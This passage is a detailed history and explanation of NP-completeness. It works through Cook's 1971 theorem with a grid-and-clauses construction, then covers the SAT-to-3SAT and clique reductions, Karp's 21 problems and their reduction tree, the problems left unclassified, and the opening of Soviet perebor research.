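Machine independence holds only if the input is written in a reasonable way. One way to test whether a number N is prime is to try every divisor up to √N. If N has n binary digits, this takes up to about 2 to the power n/2 divisions, which is exponential in n. If N is instead written in *unary*, as a row of N strokes, the input length is N, so the same method counts as polynomial although it is no faster. Theorists therefore normally require binary or decimal notation. The choice between those two doesn't matter, since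 a number is only about 3.3 times as long in binary as in decimal.

Unary is sometimes the right choice. Johnson notes that in Gödel's problem of deciding whether a formula has a proof of n symbols, n has to be written in unary to fit the modern definitions. In binary, a limit of a billion symbols takes only 30 digits to write, so exhaustive search could take doubly exponential time in the length of the input.

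The definition also breaks down if a machine can do too much in one step. Squaring 2 a hundred times produces a number with about 2¹⁰⁰ bits, since each squaring roughly doubles the length. Cook points out that this number would not fit in all the world's storage. A random-access machine that counts multiplying numbers of any length as one step can compute this number in a hundred steps, while a Turing machine would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps just to write it down. Hartmanis and Janos Simon proved in 1974 that if such a random-access machine can also combine numbers bit by bit, it can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

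Theorists exclude these machines either by counting more time for operations on longer numbers, as Cook did, or by counting each operation as one step but limiting how large the numbers can get. Proofs about ordinary algorithms must also account for the length of numbers. The standard method for solving n linear equations takes about n³ arithmetic operations. To prove that the problem is in P, one must also show that the intermediate numbers do not become too long, which is true if the method keeps fractions in lowest terms.

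### Objections to equating P with the feasible problems

An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but at a billion steps a second it would need 40 trillion years for an input of two symbols. One that takes 2 to the power n/1000 steps is exponential, yet it handles an input of 10,000 symbols in about a thousand steps. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems in P need exponents as large as 100.

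Cook replies that natural problems do not seem to behave like this. Even for linear programming, where the simplex method had seemed an exception, Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1979. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns only the algorithms people have found. Nobody can prove good lower bounds for natural problems in NP, so nobody knows the best possible exponents. Allender's defence does not depend on Cook's claim. He admits that many problems in P are not easy, and says the definition is valuable because there are good reasons to think that problems *outside* P are hard.

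Another objection to worst-case running time is that the bad inputs may be rare. Vardi (2010) reported that programs for SAT routinely handled formulas with more than a million variables. Edmonds had already acknowledged that other criteria were "equally valuable". The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson compares the focus on worst cases to the frictionless surfaces of physics, which everyone in the field knows are a simplification. Theorists also have a technical reason to focus on worst cases, because reductions preserve guarantees that cover every input but may not preserve those that cover only typical ones. Suppose an algorithm for problem B is fast on most inputs but slow on a few. A reduction from A to B may produce only the slow ones, in which case the algorithm for B is no help with A.

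Other kinds of computer could undermine the claim that all reasonable machines agree on P. Machines that make random choices once seemed a likely exception. In the 1970s they could test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, when no ordinary algorithm was known to do so. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found one in 2002. Quantum computers are a more serious challenge. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that they could factor a number in polynomial time, and no ordinary algorithm is known to do this. If none exists, P contains only the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, and the problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time form a different class.

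That would not make NP-complete problems easy. The best general quantum method for searching 2ⁿ candidates, which Lov Grover found in 1996, still takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Reductions would also remain useful. A quantum computer can carry out any ordinary reduction, so a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP.

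## Cook's 1971 theorem and its proof

A chain of reductions has to start with a problem to which every problem in NP reduces. Cook found such a problem while studying how hard it is for computers to prove theorems. He had taught mathematics at Berkeley from 1966 until the department denied him tenure, and in 1970 he moved to the University of Toronto, where he wrote his 1971 paper.

### Recognizing tautologies

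A *tautology* is a formula, built from variables with "and", "or" and "not", that is true whatever values its variables take. For example, "x or not x" is a tautology, but "x or y" is not, because it is false when both variables are false. A program can check whether a formula is a tautology by trying every assignment of true and false to its variables, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. Cook wanted to know whether every method must be slow.

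The question came from automated theorem proving, which Cook's adviser at Harvard, the logician Hao Wang, had worked on. Most theorem-proving programs dealt with the predicate calculus, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to the logic of tautologies. To prove a statement, a program assumed the opposite and searched for a contradiction. Jacques Herbrand had proved that a formula is contradictory exactly when finitely many of its special cases contradict one another in the logic of tautologies alone. The program therefore listed special cases one by one and tested the list for a contradiction after each addition. Each test amounts to checking whether some formula is a tautology.

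Cook wrote that the field "badly needs a basis for comparing and evaluating" its dozens of procedures. He proposed to measure a program by T(k), the time it needs on short formulas that can be settled by checking their first k special cases. He proved that T(k) must grow at least about as fast as √k, ignoring logarithms, and that some program keeps it to roughly 2 to the power k(log k)². Cook gave reasons why the enormous gap between these bounds would be hard to close. A polynomial T(k) would let ordinary machines simulate nondeterministic ones far faster than anyone knew how. A lower bound that grew faster than 2ᵏ would prove that no polynomial-time algorithm recognizes tautologies.

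### Cook's reductions and Karp's

The paper's best-known results concern tautologies themselves. Cook called a problem A *P-reducible* to a problem B if a machine can solve A in polynomial time with the help of an "oracle", an imaginary subroutine that answers any question about B in one step. In these terms, he proved two theorems:

- Every problem that a nondeterministic machine solves in polynomial time is P-reducible to recognizing tautologies.
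- Recognizing tautologies, recognizing tautologies of a restricted three-term form, and deciding whether one network contains a copy of another are all P-reducible to each other.

In modern terms, SAT, 3SAT and the network problem, called *subgraph isomorphism*, are NP-complete. A formula F is a tautology exactly when no assignment makes "not F" true, so a subroutine for recognizing tautologies also solves SAT, and vice versa, if the caller negates the formula and reverses the answer.

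Researchers now often call Cook's P-reductions *Cook reductions*, as Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005) notes. A Cook reduction may call the subroutine many times and combine the answers. For example, a host who wants to know whether a party needs exactly four tables can ask whether four are enough and whether three are enough. The party needs exactly four if the first answer is yes and the second is no. The reductions described so far, such as adding Fred to the guest list, are *Karp reductions*, which Karp introduced in 1972. They translate one input into another with the same answer. Johnson points out that although Cook stated his results for subroutines, his proofs essentially needed only a single translation.

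Either kind of reduction turns a polynomial-time algorithm for B into one for A, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether P equals NP. But Karp's kind allows finer distinctions. Recognizing tautologies is exactly as hard as SAT under Cook's definition, but the two may differ in difficulty under Karp's. An assignment that makes a formula true is a short proof that the formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every tautology, so recognizing tautologies may lie outside NP.

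### Writing a computation as a grid

Cook had to cover every problem in NP, so he could rely only on what they have in common, a polynomial-time checker that reads an input and a proposed proof. The answer for an input is yes exactly when some proof makes the checker accept. The reduction must turn the input into a formula that some assignment makes true exactly when such a proof exists.

The checker can be a Turing machine with one tape, since converting it from another kind of machine increases the running time by only a polynomial factor. Cook used a nondeterministic machine. In this version, the proof follows the input on the tape, which is equivalent and makes each step easier to describe.

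Consider a toy checker that accepts if the tape has two 1s in a row. It reads one square at a time from left to right and has three states:

- In state A, the last square it read was not a 1, or it has only just started.
- In state B, the last square was a 1.
- In state Y, it has found two 1s in a row and accepts. It then stays where it is and changes nothing.

Suppose the input is 01 and the proof starts with 10. The grid below records the run, with one row for each moment and one column for each square. A letter after a digit shows the machine's position and state.

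| Time | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1A | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1B | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1Y | 0 |

A cell has eight possible contents: 0 or 1 alone, or either digit with one of the three states. The formula has a variable for each possible content of each cell. For instance, one variable is true if square 3 holds 1B at time 3. A grid with 10 rows and 12 columns needs 10 × 12 × 8 = 960 variables.

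Cook used separate variables for the symbol in each square, the position of the machine and its state. His method needs only 390 variables for the same grid, but combining all three in one cell makes the rules easier to write.

### The clauses

The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or". The clauses fall into four groups.

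1. **Each cell has exactly one content.** For every cell, one clause joins its eight variables with "or", so at least one is true. Another 28 clauses, one for each pair of contents, prevent two from being true together. The 120 cells need 3,480 clauses.
2. **The first row is correct.** Square 1 holds 0A and square 2 holds 1, as the input requires. Each of the other ten squares holds either 0 or 1, which leaves the proof open. This takes 12 clauses.
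3. **The last row accepts.** A single clause with 24 terms requires one of the 12 squares to hold 0Y or 1Y.
4. **Each row follows from the row above.** The machine moves at most one square at a time, so the content of a cell depends only on the three cells above it: the one directly above and its two neighbours. Suppose squares 1, 2 and 3 hold 0A, 1 and 1 at time 1. Then square 2 must hold 1A at time 2. As a clause, this becomes "square 1 does not hold 0A at time 1, or square 2 does not hold 1 at time 1, or square 3 does not hold 1 at time 1, or square 2 holds 1A at time 2". Three cells have 8³ = 512 combinations of contents, so each cell needs at most 512 of these clauses. Cells at the edge have only two cells above them and need at most 64. Rows 2 to 10 together need at most 47,232.

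The whole formula has at most 50,725 clauses, and it can be satisfied exactly when the input has a valid proof. If some proof makes the checker accept, we can fill in the grid from that run and set each variable to match, which makes every clause true. Conversely, if some assignment makes every clause true, the first group of clauses ensures that each cell has exactly one content. The first row then shows the input followed by some proof, each later row shows the checker's next step, and the last row shows that it accepts, so the input has a valid proof.

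The toy problem is trivial, because a proof made entirely of 1s always works. But the construction is the same for a checker that verifies seating plans, except for the number of possible cell contents, the size of the grid and the list of legal moves.

### Why the formula stays short

A checker that takes at most T steps needs T + 1 rows and about the same number of columns, since it cannot move further than T squares. The number of possible contents of a cell, c, depends on the checker but not on the input. The formula therefore has about c × T² variables, and each cell adds at most 1 + c(c − 1)/2 + c³ clauses, a fixed number. If the checker takes n² steps on an input of length n, the numbers of variables and clauses grow like n⁴. Numbering the variables increases the formula's length by only a logarithmic factor.

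These formulas can be very long. A grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with eight possible contents per cell, gives 8 million variables and over 500 million clauses. But the formula's length and the time needed to write it out are both polynomial. The translation only writes down the rules that a successful run of the checker would have to obey, without running the checker or searching for a proof.

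The construction works because a Turing machine acts locally. The next content of a cell depends on only three cells in the row above, which have 512 possible combinations however long the row is. If it depended on the whole row, a 12-cell row would have 8¹², or about 69 billion, combinations, and the number would grow exponentially with the row's length. Because of this locality, the clauses can describe every possible run without listing any. The small grid can be filled in about 10¹⁰⁸ ways, but some 50,000 clauses exclude all but the accepting runs.

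Before Cook, Turing had described a machine in logic in 1936, using the predicate calculus. Wang's work of the early 1960s used square tiles with coloured edges that must match those of their neighbours, which also builds a large pattern from local rules. Zhang (2022), in *50 Years of Computational Complexity*, argues that Wang's method inspired Cook's and notes that Cook later gave Wang credit. Turing and Wang set no time limit, so they needed the quantifier "for all" to describe an endless grid. A polynomial time limit makes the grid finite, so variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" are enough.

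Cook compared the role of recognizing tautologies in polynomial-time computation to that of the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops, in computation without a time limit. He saw no way to adapt Turing's diagonal argument, but thought the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm recognizes tautologies was "worth spending considerable effort trying to prove".

After setting out the formula, Cook called the remaining verification "straightforward", but it is hard to write in a form that a computer can check. Senellart and Gnatenko (2026), in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, report that one team wrote about 19,000 lines for the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, and concluded that using Turing machines for such work was infeasible. In 2021, Lennard Gäher and Fabian Kunze produced a computer-checked proof of what is now called the Cook–Levin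 theorem, largely by replacing Turing machines with a model of computation based on functions. Frank Balbach completed one with multi-tape Turing machines in 2023. Senellart and Gnatenko defined NP by the logical formulas that describe its problems, without referring to machines or running time, and proved the theorem in both that form and the textbook one.

### From SAT to 3SAT

The clauses in the grid formula have different lengths, up to 24 terms in the example. To prove that 3SAT is NP-complete, it remains to replace the long ones. Take a clause with four terms:

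a or b or c or d

Add a new variable z that appears nowhere else, and write two clauses instead:

(a or b or z) and (not z or c or d)

If a or b is true, setting z to false makes both new clauses true. If c or d is true, setting z to true does the same. If all four are false, the first clause requires z to be true and the second requires it to be false, so no value works. The new pair can therefore be made true exactly when the old clause is true.

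A clause with k terms, where k is more than three, becomes a chain of k − 2 three-term clauses, using k − 3 new variables, so the 24-term clause in the example becomes 22 clauses. A clause with fewer than three terms can repeat one of them. After these changes, the toy formula has at most 97,426 clauses, not quite twice as many as before. Cook carried out the equivalent step for tautologies.

The same trick cannot reduce clauses to two terms. Each clause in the middle of a chain needs one new variable to link it to the clause before and another for the clause after, which leaves no room for an original term. Cook observed that the two-term case has a polynomial-time algorithm, which follows from a procedure Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960. If "x or y" must be true and x is false, then y must be true, which may force the value of another variable, and so on, just as seating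 Ana forced the places of the other guests when there were two tables.

### Finding one network inside another

Cook's last reduction turns a 3SAT formula into a problem about a network. For a formula with k clauses, it draws a point for each term in each clause, 3k points in all. It joins two points with a line unless they come from the same clause or contradict each other, as x and "not x" do. The problem is then to decide whether the network contains k points that are all joined to one another.

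Consider this formula:

(x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z) and (x or not y or z)

The formula gives nine points. The x from the first clause, the y from the second and the z from the third are all joined to each other, so setting x, y and z to true makes the formula true. In general, if a formula has k clauses, any k points that are all joined to each other must come from different clauses, because no line joins two points from the same clause. None of these terms contradict each other, so one assignment can make them all true, which gives every clause a true term. Conversely, an assignment that makes the formula true gives each clause at least one true term, and choosing one from each clause gives k points that are all joined to each other.

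Cook stated the result for the more general problem of finding a copy of one given network inside another. He attached small networks to the points, a different one for each clause, so that each point of the first network would match a term from its own clause. This was unnecessary, because any k points that are all joined to one another already come from different clauses. Johnson therefore describes the result as the special case now known as the *clique problem*.

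The proof of the first theorem must describe how a Turing machine works. The reductions to 3SAT and to networks do not involve machines, and each takes only a short passage in Cook's paper. Anyone who accepted the first theorem could write a similar reduction without working through the grid again.

### Two problems left unclassified

Cook could not add two natural problems to the list, one of which was testing whether a number is prime. He wrote that a reduction from tautologies to primes "would seem to require some deep results in number theory". The polynomial-time primality test of 2002 explains the difficulty, since such a reduction would now prove that P equals NP.

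The other was *graph isomorphism*, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Unlike subgraph isomorphism, it requires the two networks to match completely. Derek Corneil had a conjecture that implied a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem, and Cook thought that a reduction from tautologies would probably upset that conjecture. In his Turing Award lecture, Cook reported that Eugene Luks had found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1980 for networks in which no point has more than a fixed number of lines. The general problem has remained hard to classify, and Senellart and Gnatenko give it its own class in their catalogue.

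Cook also tried to show that the Davis–Putnam procedure needs more than polynomial time on some series of formulas, but he had not found such a series when the paper appeared.

### How the paper was received

Cook presented the paper on the afternoon of 4 May 1971, at the third STOC, in a hotel in Shaker Heights, Ohio. The conference had 143 attendees, according to Computational Complexity's *Forty Years of P v NP* (2011).

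Some stories say that the programme committee almost rejected Cook's paper, but Johnson calls them apocryphal and thinks them unlikely. Even if the stories are true, Cook's recollections suggest that the committee was not judging the theorem. Chen (2011), in *Cook's Theory and Twentieth Century Mathematics*, quotes Cook as saying that he rushed an abstract to meet the deadline and had the idea of NP-completeness only after its acceptance. He added the idea to the version in the proceedings, which explains why a paper famous for NP-completeness has a title about theorem proving. In *An Interview with Stephen Cook* (Frana, 2002), he likewise says that the idea came "immediately before giving the paper". Zhang adds that it was fairly easy to get a paper into STOC at the time.

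Accounts of how Cook's result was received differ. Computational Complexity's *Where was Cook's Talk?* (2002) states that the talk did not immediately cause much excitement. Johnson writes that people recognized the paper's significance as soon as it appeared. He was a graduate student at MIT and attended his first conference the following year, so he cannot have seen how the audience in Ohio reacted. But he did see Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer include Cook's results in their algorithms course at MIT in the autumn of 1971. The talk may well have drawn little attention while a few specialists quickly understood the printed paper.

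Cook told Frana that many people already felt that certain problems "just seemed to be hard", and that he had supplied a definition and a result. He had not realized how many natural problems were NP-complete, which Karp began to show within a year.

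## Karp's 1972 paper and its 21 problems

In 1971, Richard Karp was a professor at Berkeley and was not following complexity theory closely. He recalls in *The Mysteries of Algorithms* that Cook's paper caught his eye because he knew people who wanted to solve SAT problems. He also realized that NP contained yes-or-no versions of all the seemingly intractable problems he had met in twelve years of work on optimization.

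### What Karp already knew

Karp had joined IBM's research division in 1959, in a group that was writing a program to design logic circuits with as few parts as possible. Karp (1986), in *Combinatorics, Complexity, and Randomness*, admits that despite its elegant shortcuts, the program simply tried one circuit after another in order of cost. The number of circuits rose so steeply with the number of inputs that the program could solve only toy examples.

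Around the same time, Karp and his IBM colleague Michael Held took up the *travelling salesman problem*, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. For n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. With 20 cities, a computer that tries a million tours a second would need more than a thousand years to try them all.

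Held and Karp rediscovered a shortcut that Richard Bellman had already pointed out. Once the salesman has visited a certain ten cities and is in one of them, the order of the earlier visits doesn't affect the rest of the trip. For each set of visited cities and each current city, a program needs to store only the shortest route so far. This cuts the work to about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, but in practice the method could handle at most 16 cities. Later they found a good way to calculate a lower bound on the length of all tours that use certain roads and avoid others. If that bound was longer than a tour the program had already found, it could discard the whole group. The program solved problems with as many as 65 cities and was briefly the best in the world.

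Karp knew that a huge number of candidate solutions does not make a problem hard. There are n! ways to pair n men with n women, yet the Hungarian algorithm finds the cheapest pairing in about n³ steps. In 1967 Karp corrected a flaw that made a standard algorithm for network flows very slow on some contrived inputs. When he presented this at Princeton, he learned that Edmonds had reported very similar results to the same seminar a week earlier. They began to work together, and Karp adopted Edmonds's polynomial-time standard for separating tractable problems from intractable ones. It made him think for the first time that a proof might settle whether the travelling salesman problem is intractable.

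Karp learned about reductions from Hartley Rogers's textbook on computability theory, the study of which problems algorithms can solve. Logicians show that a problem has no algorithm by reducing an unsolvable problem, such as the halting problem, to it. Karp wondered whether reductions could be used similarly in complexity theory, but did not see how. He dates this to 1965 in the 1986 lecture and to the late 1960s in his 2010 introduction. The later date fits better, since Rogers's book came out in 1967.

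People who worked on optimization also had a rough idea of a universal problem. In 1960 George Dantzig showed how to express several well-known problems as *integer programming*, which asks whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution in whole numbers. Karp saw Cook's theorem as a precise version of this idea. With Cook's definitions, the universality of a problem "could become a theorem, rather than an informal thesis".

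### The tree of reductions

Karp first presented his results at a seminar in the home of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and a few months later at a symposium at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. He remembers the symposium being in April 1972, while Johnson says March. The proceedings' title, as recorded in dblp's *Complexity of Computer Computations 1972*, gives 20–22 March.

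Karp's paper seems to have been the first to use the names P and NP, according to Johnson. Karp called NP-complete problems "polynomial complete". Inkulu lists the 21 problems, which fall into four groups, in *A few problems related to class NP*. Each problem except SAT has a parent, the problem Karp reduced to it.

| Group | Problem | Question | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and inequalities | SAT | Can some assignment make the formula true? | None (Cook's theorem) |
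| | 3SAT | The same, with at most three terms per clause | SAT |
| | 0–1 integer programming | Can the linear inequalities all hold if every variable is 0 or 1? | SAT |
| Networks | Clique | Do some k points have a line between every two of them? | SAT |
| | Vertex cover | Can k points touch every line? | Clique |
| | Feedback node set | Can removing k points break every loop of arrows? | Vertex cover |
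| | Feedback arc set | Can removing k arrows break every loop of arrows? | Vertex cover |
| | Directed Hamiltonian circuit | Can a round trip along the arrows visit every point exactly once? | Vertex cover |
| | Undirected Hamiltonian circuit | The same, with two-way lines | Directed Hamiltonian circuit |
| | Chromatic number | Are k colours enough if neighbouring points must differ? | 3SAT |
| | Clique cover | Can k cliques include every point? | Chromatic number |
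| | Steiner tree | Can lines of total length at most k connect certain points? | Exact cover |
| | Max cut | Can a division of the points into two groups cut lines of total weight at least k? | Partition |
| Sets | Set packing | Are there k sets with no item in common between any two? | Clique |
| | Set covering | Do some k sets together contain every item? | Vertex cover |
| | Exact cover | Do some of the sets contain every item exactly once? | Chromatic number |
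| | Hitting set | Can a choice of items include exactly one from each set? | Exact cover |
| | 3-dimensional matching | Can triples drawn from three equal groups use every member exactly once? | Exact cover |
| Numbers and schedules | Knapsack | Do some of the numbers add up to a given total? | Exact cover |
| | Partition | Do some of the numbers add up to half of their overall sum? | Knapsack |
| | Job sequencing | Can one machine do all the jobs with lateness penalties of at most k? | Knapsack |

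Johnson's count of 19 new problems leaves out SAT and 3SAT. It includes clique, although Cook's proof had in effect covered that too.

The longest branch of Karp's tree takes six reductions, from SAT through 3SAT, chromatic number, exact cover, knapsack and partition to max cut. Reducing each of the 21 problems directly to each of the others would take 21 × 20 = 420 reductions. Karp needed only 20, because SAT reduces to every other problem through the tree, and all 21 problems are in NP and therefore reduce to SAT by Cook's theorem.

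Some of the reductions are very short. To turn a formula into a 0–1 integer programming problem, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "x or y or not z" then becomes x + y + (1 − z) ≥ 1, because the left side is the number of true terms.

The travelling salesman problem is not on the list, but one more reduction shows that its yes-or-no version, which asks whether a tour no longer than some target exists, is also NP-complete. The reduction starts from the undirected Hamiltonian circuit problem, which asks whether a network has a round trip that visits every point once. It treats the network's n points as cities and sets the distance between two cities to 1 if a line joins them and 2 otherwise. A tour of length n exists exactly when the network has such a round trip.

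Most of the reductions came easily, but Karp could not prove that the Hamiltonian circuit problem is NP-complete. Robert Tarjan and Karp's Berkeley colleague Eugene Lawler independently found proofs. Johnson reports that Karp credited a few of the paper's proofs to Lawler, Tarjan and "the Algorithms Seminar at Cornell".

The step from one-way to two-way Hamiltonian circuits replaces each town with three points in a row: an entrance, a middle and an exit. Lines join the entrance to the middle and the middle to the exit. An arrow from town A to town B becomes a two-way line between A's exit and B's entrance. The middle point has only two lines, so a round trip that visits it must use both and go straight through the town. All the other lines run between an exit and an entrance, so the trip passes through every town in the same direction. If that direction is backwards, reversing the trip gives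 one that follows the arrows. Theorists call a small piece like this, built to imitate one part of the original problem, a *gadget*.

Karp gave talks on the results at several universities in the months after the symposium. Most people saw why they mattered, but one eminent complexity theorist felt that Karp was "merely giving a bunch of examples". Karp concedes that this was right in a sense. But in Kuhn's terms, the subject lacked solved examples. Cook's paper had shown how to treat one combinatorial problem, and Karp's treated routing, packing, scheduling and colouring problems in the same way.

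The results show that either all of the problems can be solved in polynomial time or none can, but they don't show that any of them is hard. In the symposium's panel discussion, John Hopcroft called it "reasonably safe" to predict that nobody would prove within five years that any of these problems needs more than quadratic time. Johnson noted in 2012 that there was still no such proof. The known algorithms have improved more than Karp might have expected. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm, announced by OpenAI in October 2026, that solves 3SAT in slightly less than exponential time, which is still far from polynomial.

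### From a formula to a clique to a vertex cover

Two reductions near the top of the tree show how a question about logic becomes a question about networks. Take this formula:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (not x or y or not z)

Karp used essentially the same graph as Cook, but applied it to clauses of any length. A formula with nine literals gives a graph with nine vertices, one for each literal. An edge joins two literals if they are in different clauses and do not contradict each other.

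There are 27 pairs of points from different clauses. Six of these pairs are contradictions:

- x in the first clause contradicts "not x" in the second and in the third.
- y in the first clause contradicts "not y" in the second, and z in the first contradicts "not z" in the third.
- "Not y" and z in the second clause contradict y and "not z" in the third.

The network therefore has 27 − 6 = 21 lines. The formula has three clauses, so the question is whether the network has a clique of three points.

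**If the formula can be satisfied, the network has a 3-clique.** Setting x to false and y to true satisfies this formula, whatever the value of z. As in Cook's proof, one true term from each clause gives the clique. Here, those terms are y from the first clause and "not x" from the second and third.

If the network has a 3-clique, the formula can be satisfied. The clique must have one point in each clause. Its three terms do not contradict each other, so a single assignment can make them all true. Any variable that does not appear in the clique can take either value.

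Vertex cover looks different. Suppose the lines are streets and the points are junctions. A guard at a junction can watch every street that meets there, and the question is whether k guards can watch all the streets.

The reduction from clique to vertex cover replaces the network with its *complement*, which has the same points but joins two of them exactly when the original does not. The original has lines between 21 of the 36 pairs of points, so the complement has 36 − 21 = 15 lines. Nine of these form three triangles, one for each clause, and the other six link the contradictory terms. The complement has a vertex cover of 9 − 3 = 6 points exactly when the original has a 3-clique.

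In the complement, no lines join the three points of the clique, so every line has at least one end among the other six points. Those six therefore form a vertex cover. In the example, they are x and z from the first clause, "not y" and z from the second, and y and "not z" from the third.

Suppose six points form a cover, meaning that they touch all 15 lines. A line between two of the remaining three points would touch none of those six, so no such line exists. In the original network, those three points therefore have a line between every two of them and form a clique.

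Five points are not enough, because covering the three lines of a triangle takes at least two of its points. A cover of six must use exactly two points from each triangle, and the points left out are terms that can all be true together. The same argument works for any network of n points, which has a clique of size k exactly when its complement has a vertex cover of size n − k.

Both translations are quick. A 3SAT formula with 100 clauses gives 300 points, and a program must check 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 pairs to decide where to draw the lines.

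### A procedure others could repeat

Once vertex cover has been proved NP-complete, it can be used to prove that set covering is too. Suppose a firm needs speakers of certain languages and has a list of applicants with the languages each one speaks. Deciding whether it can hire k applicants who between them speak every language it needs is a set covering problem, with applicants as sets and languages as items. The proof for set covering follows the five steps that researchers still use.

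1. **Show that the problem is in NP.** A list of k applicants is a short proof, and the firm can check it by ticking off the languages. Without this step, the argument would show only that the problem is NP-hard.
2. **Choose a known NP-complete problem.** Vertex cover is a good choice because it also asks for a few things that together reach everything.
3. **Build the translation.** Given a network and a number k, invent a language for each line and an applicant for each point. Each applicant speaks the languages of the lines that meet at that point, so exactly two applicants speak each language. Keep the same k.
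4. **Prove both directions.** If k points touch every line, the matching k applicants speak every language. If k applicants speak every language, the matching k points touch every line. Proving only the first direction would not be enough. Translating every network into a firm with one applicant who speaks everything would pass that test, but it would reveal nothing about vertex cover.
5. **Check the size.** A network with n points and m lines produces n applicants and m languages, with 2m entries in the applicants' lists. A translation that created an applicant for every *set* of points would need 2ⁿ of them and would not count.

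The third step takes the most ingenuity.

Yes-or-no questions are less restrictive than they may seem. A firm that wants the smallest possible staff can ask whether ten applicants are enough, then five, then seven, halving the range each time. A fast method for the yes-or-no problem therefore finds the smallest number quickly too.

### Three problems that Karp could not classify

Karp was frustrated that he could neither find polynomial-time algorithms for three further problems in NP nor prove them NP-complete. In the paper he called them linear inequalities, nonprimes and graph isomorphism.

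#### Linear programming

The linear inequalities problem is to decide whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution when the variables can be fractions. It is the yes-or-no version of linear programming. Restricting the variables to 0 and 1 turns it into one of Karp's 21 NP-complete problems.

Khachiyan's polynomial-time algorithm of 1979 starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in many dimensions, large enough to contain a solution if there is one. The algorithm tests the centre. If the centre violates an inequality, any solutions lie in one half of the ellipsoid, so the algorithm encloses that half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats the test. It stops when the centre satisfies every inequality or the ellipsoid has become too small to hold the solutions.

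The number of rounds depends on how many digits the numbers in the inequalities have. In a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, the number of steps does not depend on the number of digits. For example, adding up a hundred numbers takes 99 additions whether they have three digits or thirty. Karp believes that he and Edmonds were perhaps the first to point out this distinction, in their work on network flows. Whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm became one of the main open questions in optimization.

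OpenAI answered it in November 2026 with an algorithm of this kind, Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. OpenAI also showed that no such algorithm can be based on the traditional simplex method, which walks from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided solid. OpenAI proved that on some solids, the shortest walk between two corners is longer than any polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Huiberts sees little practical importance in this, partly because real simplex programs shift the inequalities slightly and so do not keep to the exact corners.

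#### Primality

The nonprimes problem asks whether a number is composite. It is in NP because a factor is a proof that can be checked by division. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime number has a short proof that it is prime. This made it unlikely that nonprimes was NP-complete, because if it were, every no answer to a problem in NP would also have a short proof, including the answer that a formula cannot be satisfied.

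The polynomial-time primality test that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found in 2002 builds on the old fact that N divides all the middle coefficients of (x + 1)ᴺ exactly when N is prime. For example, 3 divides both middle coefficients of (x + 1)³ = x³ + 3x² + 3x + 1, but 4 does not divide the 6 in (x + 1)⁴ = x⁴ + 4x³ + 6x² + 4x + 1. For a number of 100 digits, the expansion has far too many terms to write down. The three researchers replaced it with its remainder after division by xʳ − 1, which has at most r terms, and repeated the test with other small numbers in place of 1. They proved that a fairly small r and a limited number of repetitions are enough, once a separate check has ruled out numbers that are powers of smaller ones.

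#### Graph isomorphism

Graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points, has proved the hardest of the three to classify. In 2015 László Babai announced the best general algorithm, which takes at most about 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ steps for networks with n points, where c is some constant. This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have an algorithm about that fast.

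Other evidence also suggests that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete. Karp's paper alluded to a ladder of classes above NP. For a problem in NP, the question is whether *some* proof works. Higher classes contain questions such as whether some first move in a game wins against *every* reply, with more alternations between "some" and "every" at each level. Computational Complexity explains that several groups' results, combined in 1987, imply that this ladder would collapse to a fixed level if graph isomorphism were NP-complete. Most theorists think the ladder goes on forever.

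None of this puts the problem in P, and it appears to be still unclassified.

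## Soviet research on exhaustive search and Levin's independent discovery

Soviet mathematicians had been arguing about exhaustive search, or *perebor*, for almost twenty years before Cook's and Karp's papers reached them. One of them had conjectured that some problems have no better method and had published what he considered a proof, but several colleagues did not accept it. Leonid Levin, a student in Moscow, knew this dispute well. In 1971 he arrived at much the same theorem as Cook, and at a second theorem about the fastest possible way to search.

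### Minimal circuits

In the 1950s Alexei Liapunov and Sergei Yablonsky led seminars at Moscow University on theoretical cybernetics, a new subject that covered circuits, codes, automata and computer programs. Boris Trakhtenbrot, a logician at a teachers' college in Penza, south-east of Moscow, took part by letter and on visits. His *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (1984) gives a detailed account of what followed, although he was a party to the quarrel.

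One of the seminars' main problems came from Claude Shannon's work on switching circuits. The problem is to find, for any on/off function of n switches, a circuit with as few contacts as possible. For example, suppose a staircase light should be on exactly when switches x and y are in the same position. Two parallel wires can do this with four contacts. One wire has two contacts that close when x and y are up, and the other has two that close when x and y are down. As Karp's group at IBM found, trying all circuits in order of size soon becomes hopeless. No function of two variables needs more than four contacts, and the limits for three and four variables are 8 and 13. There are about 4.3 billion functions of five variables, and in 1984 nobody knew the limit for them.

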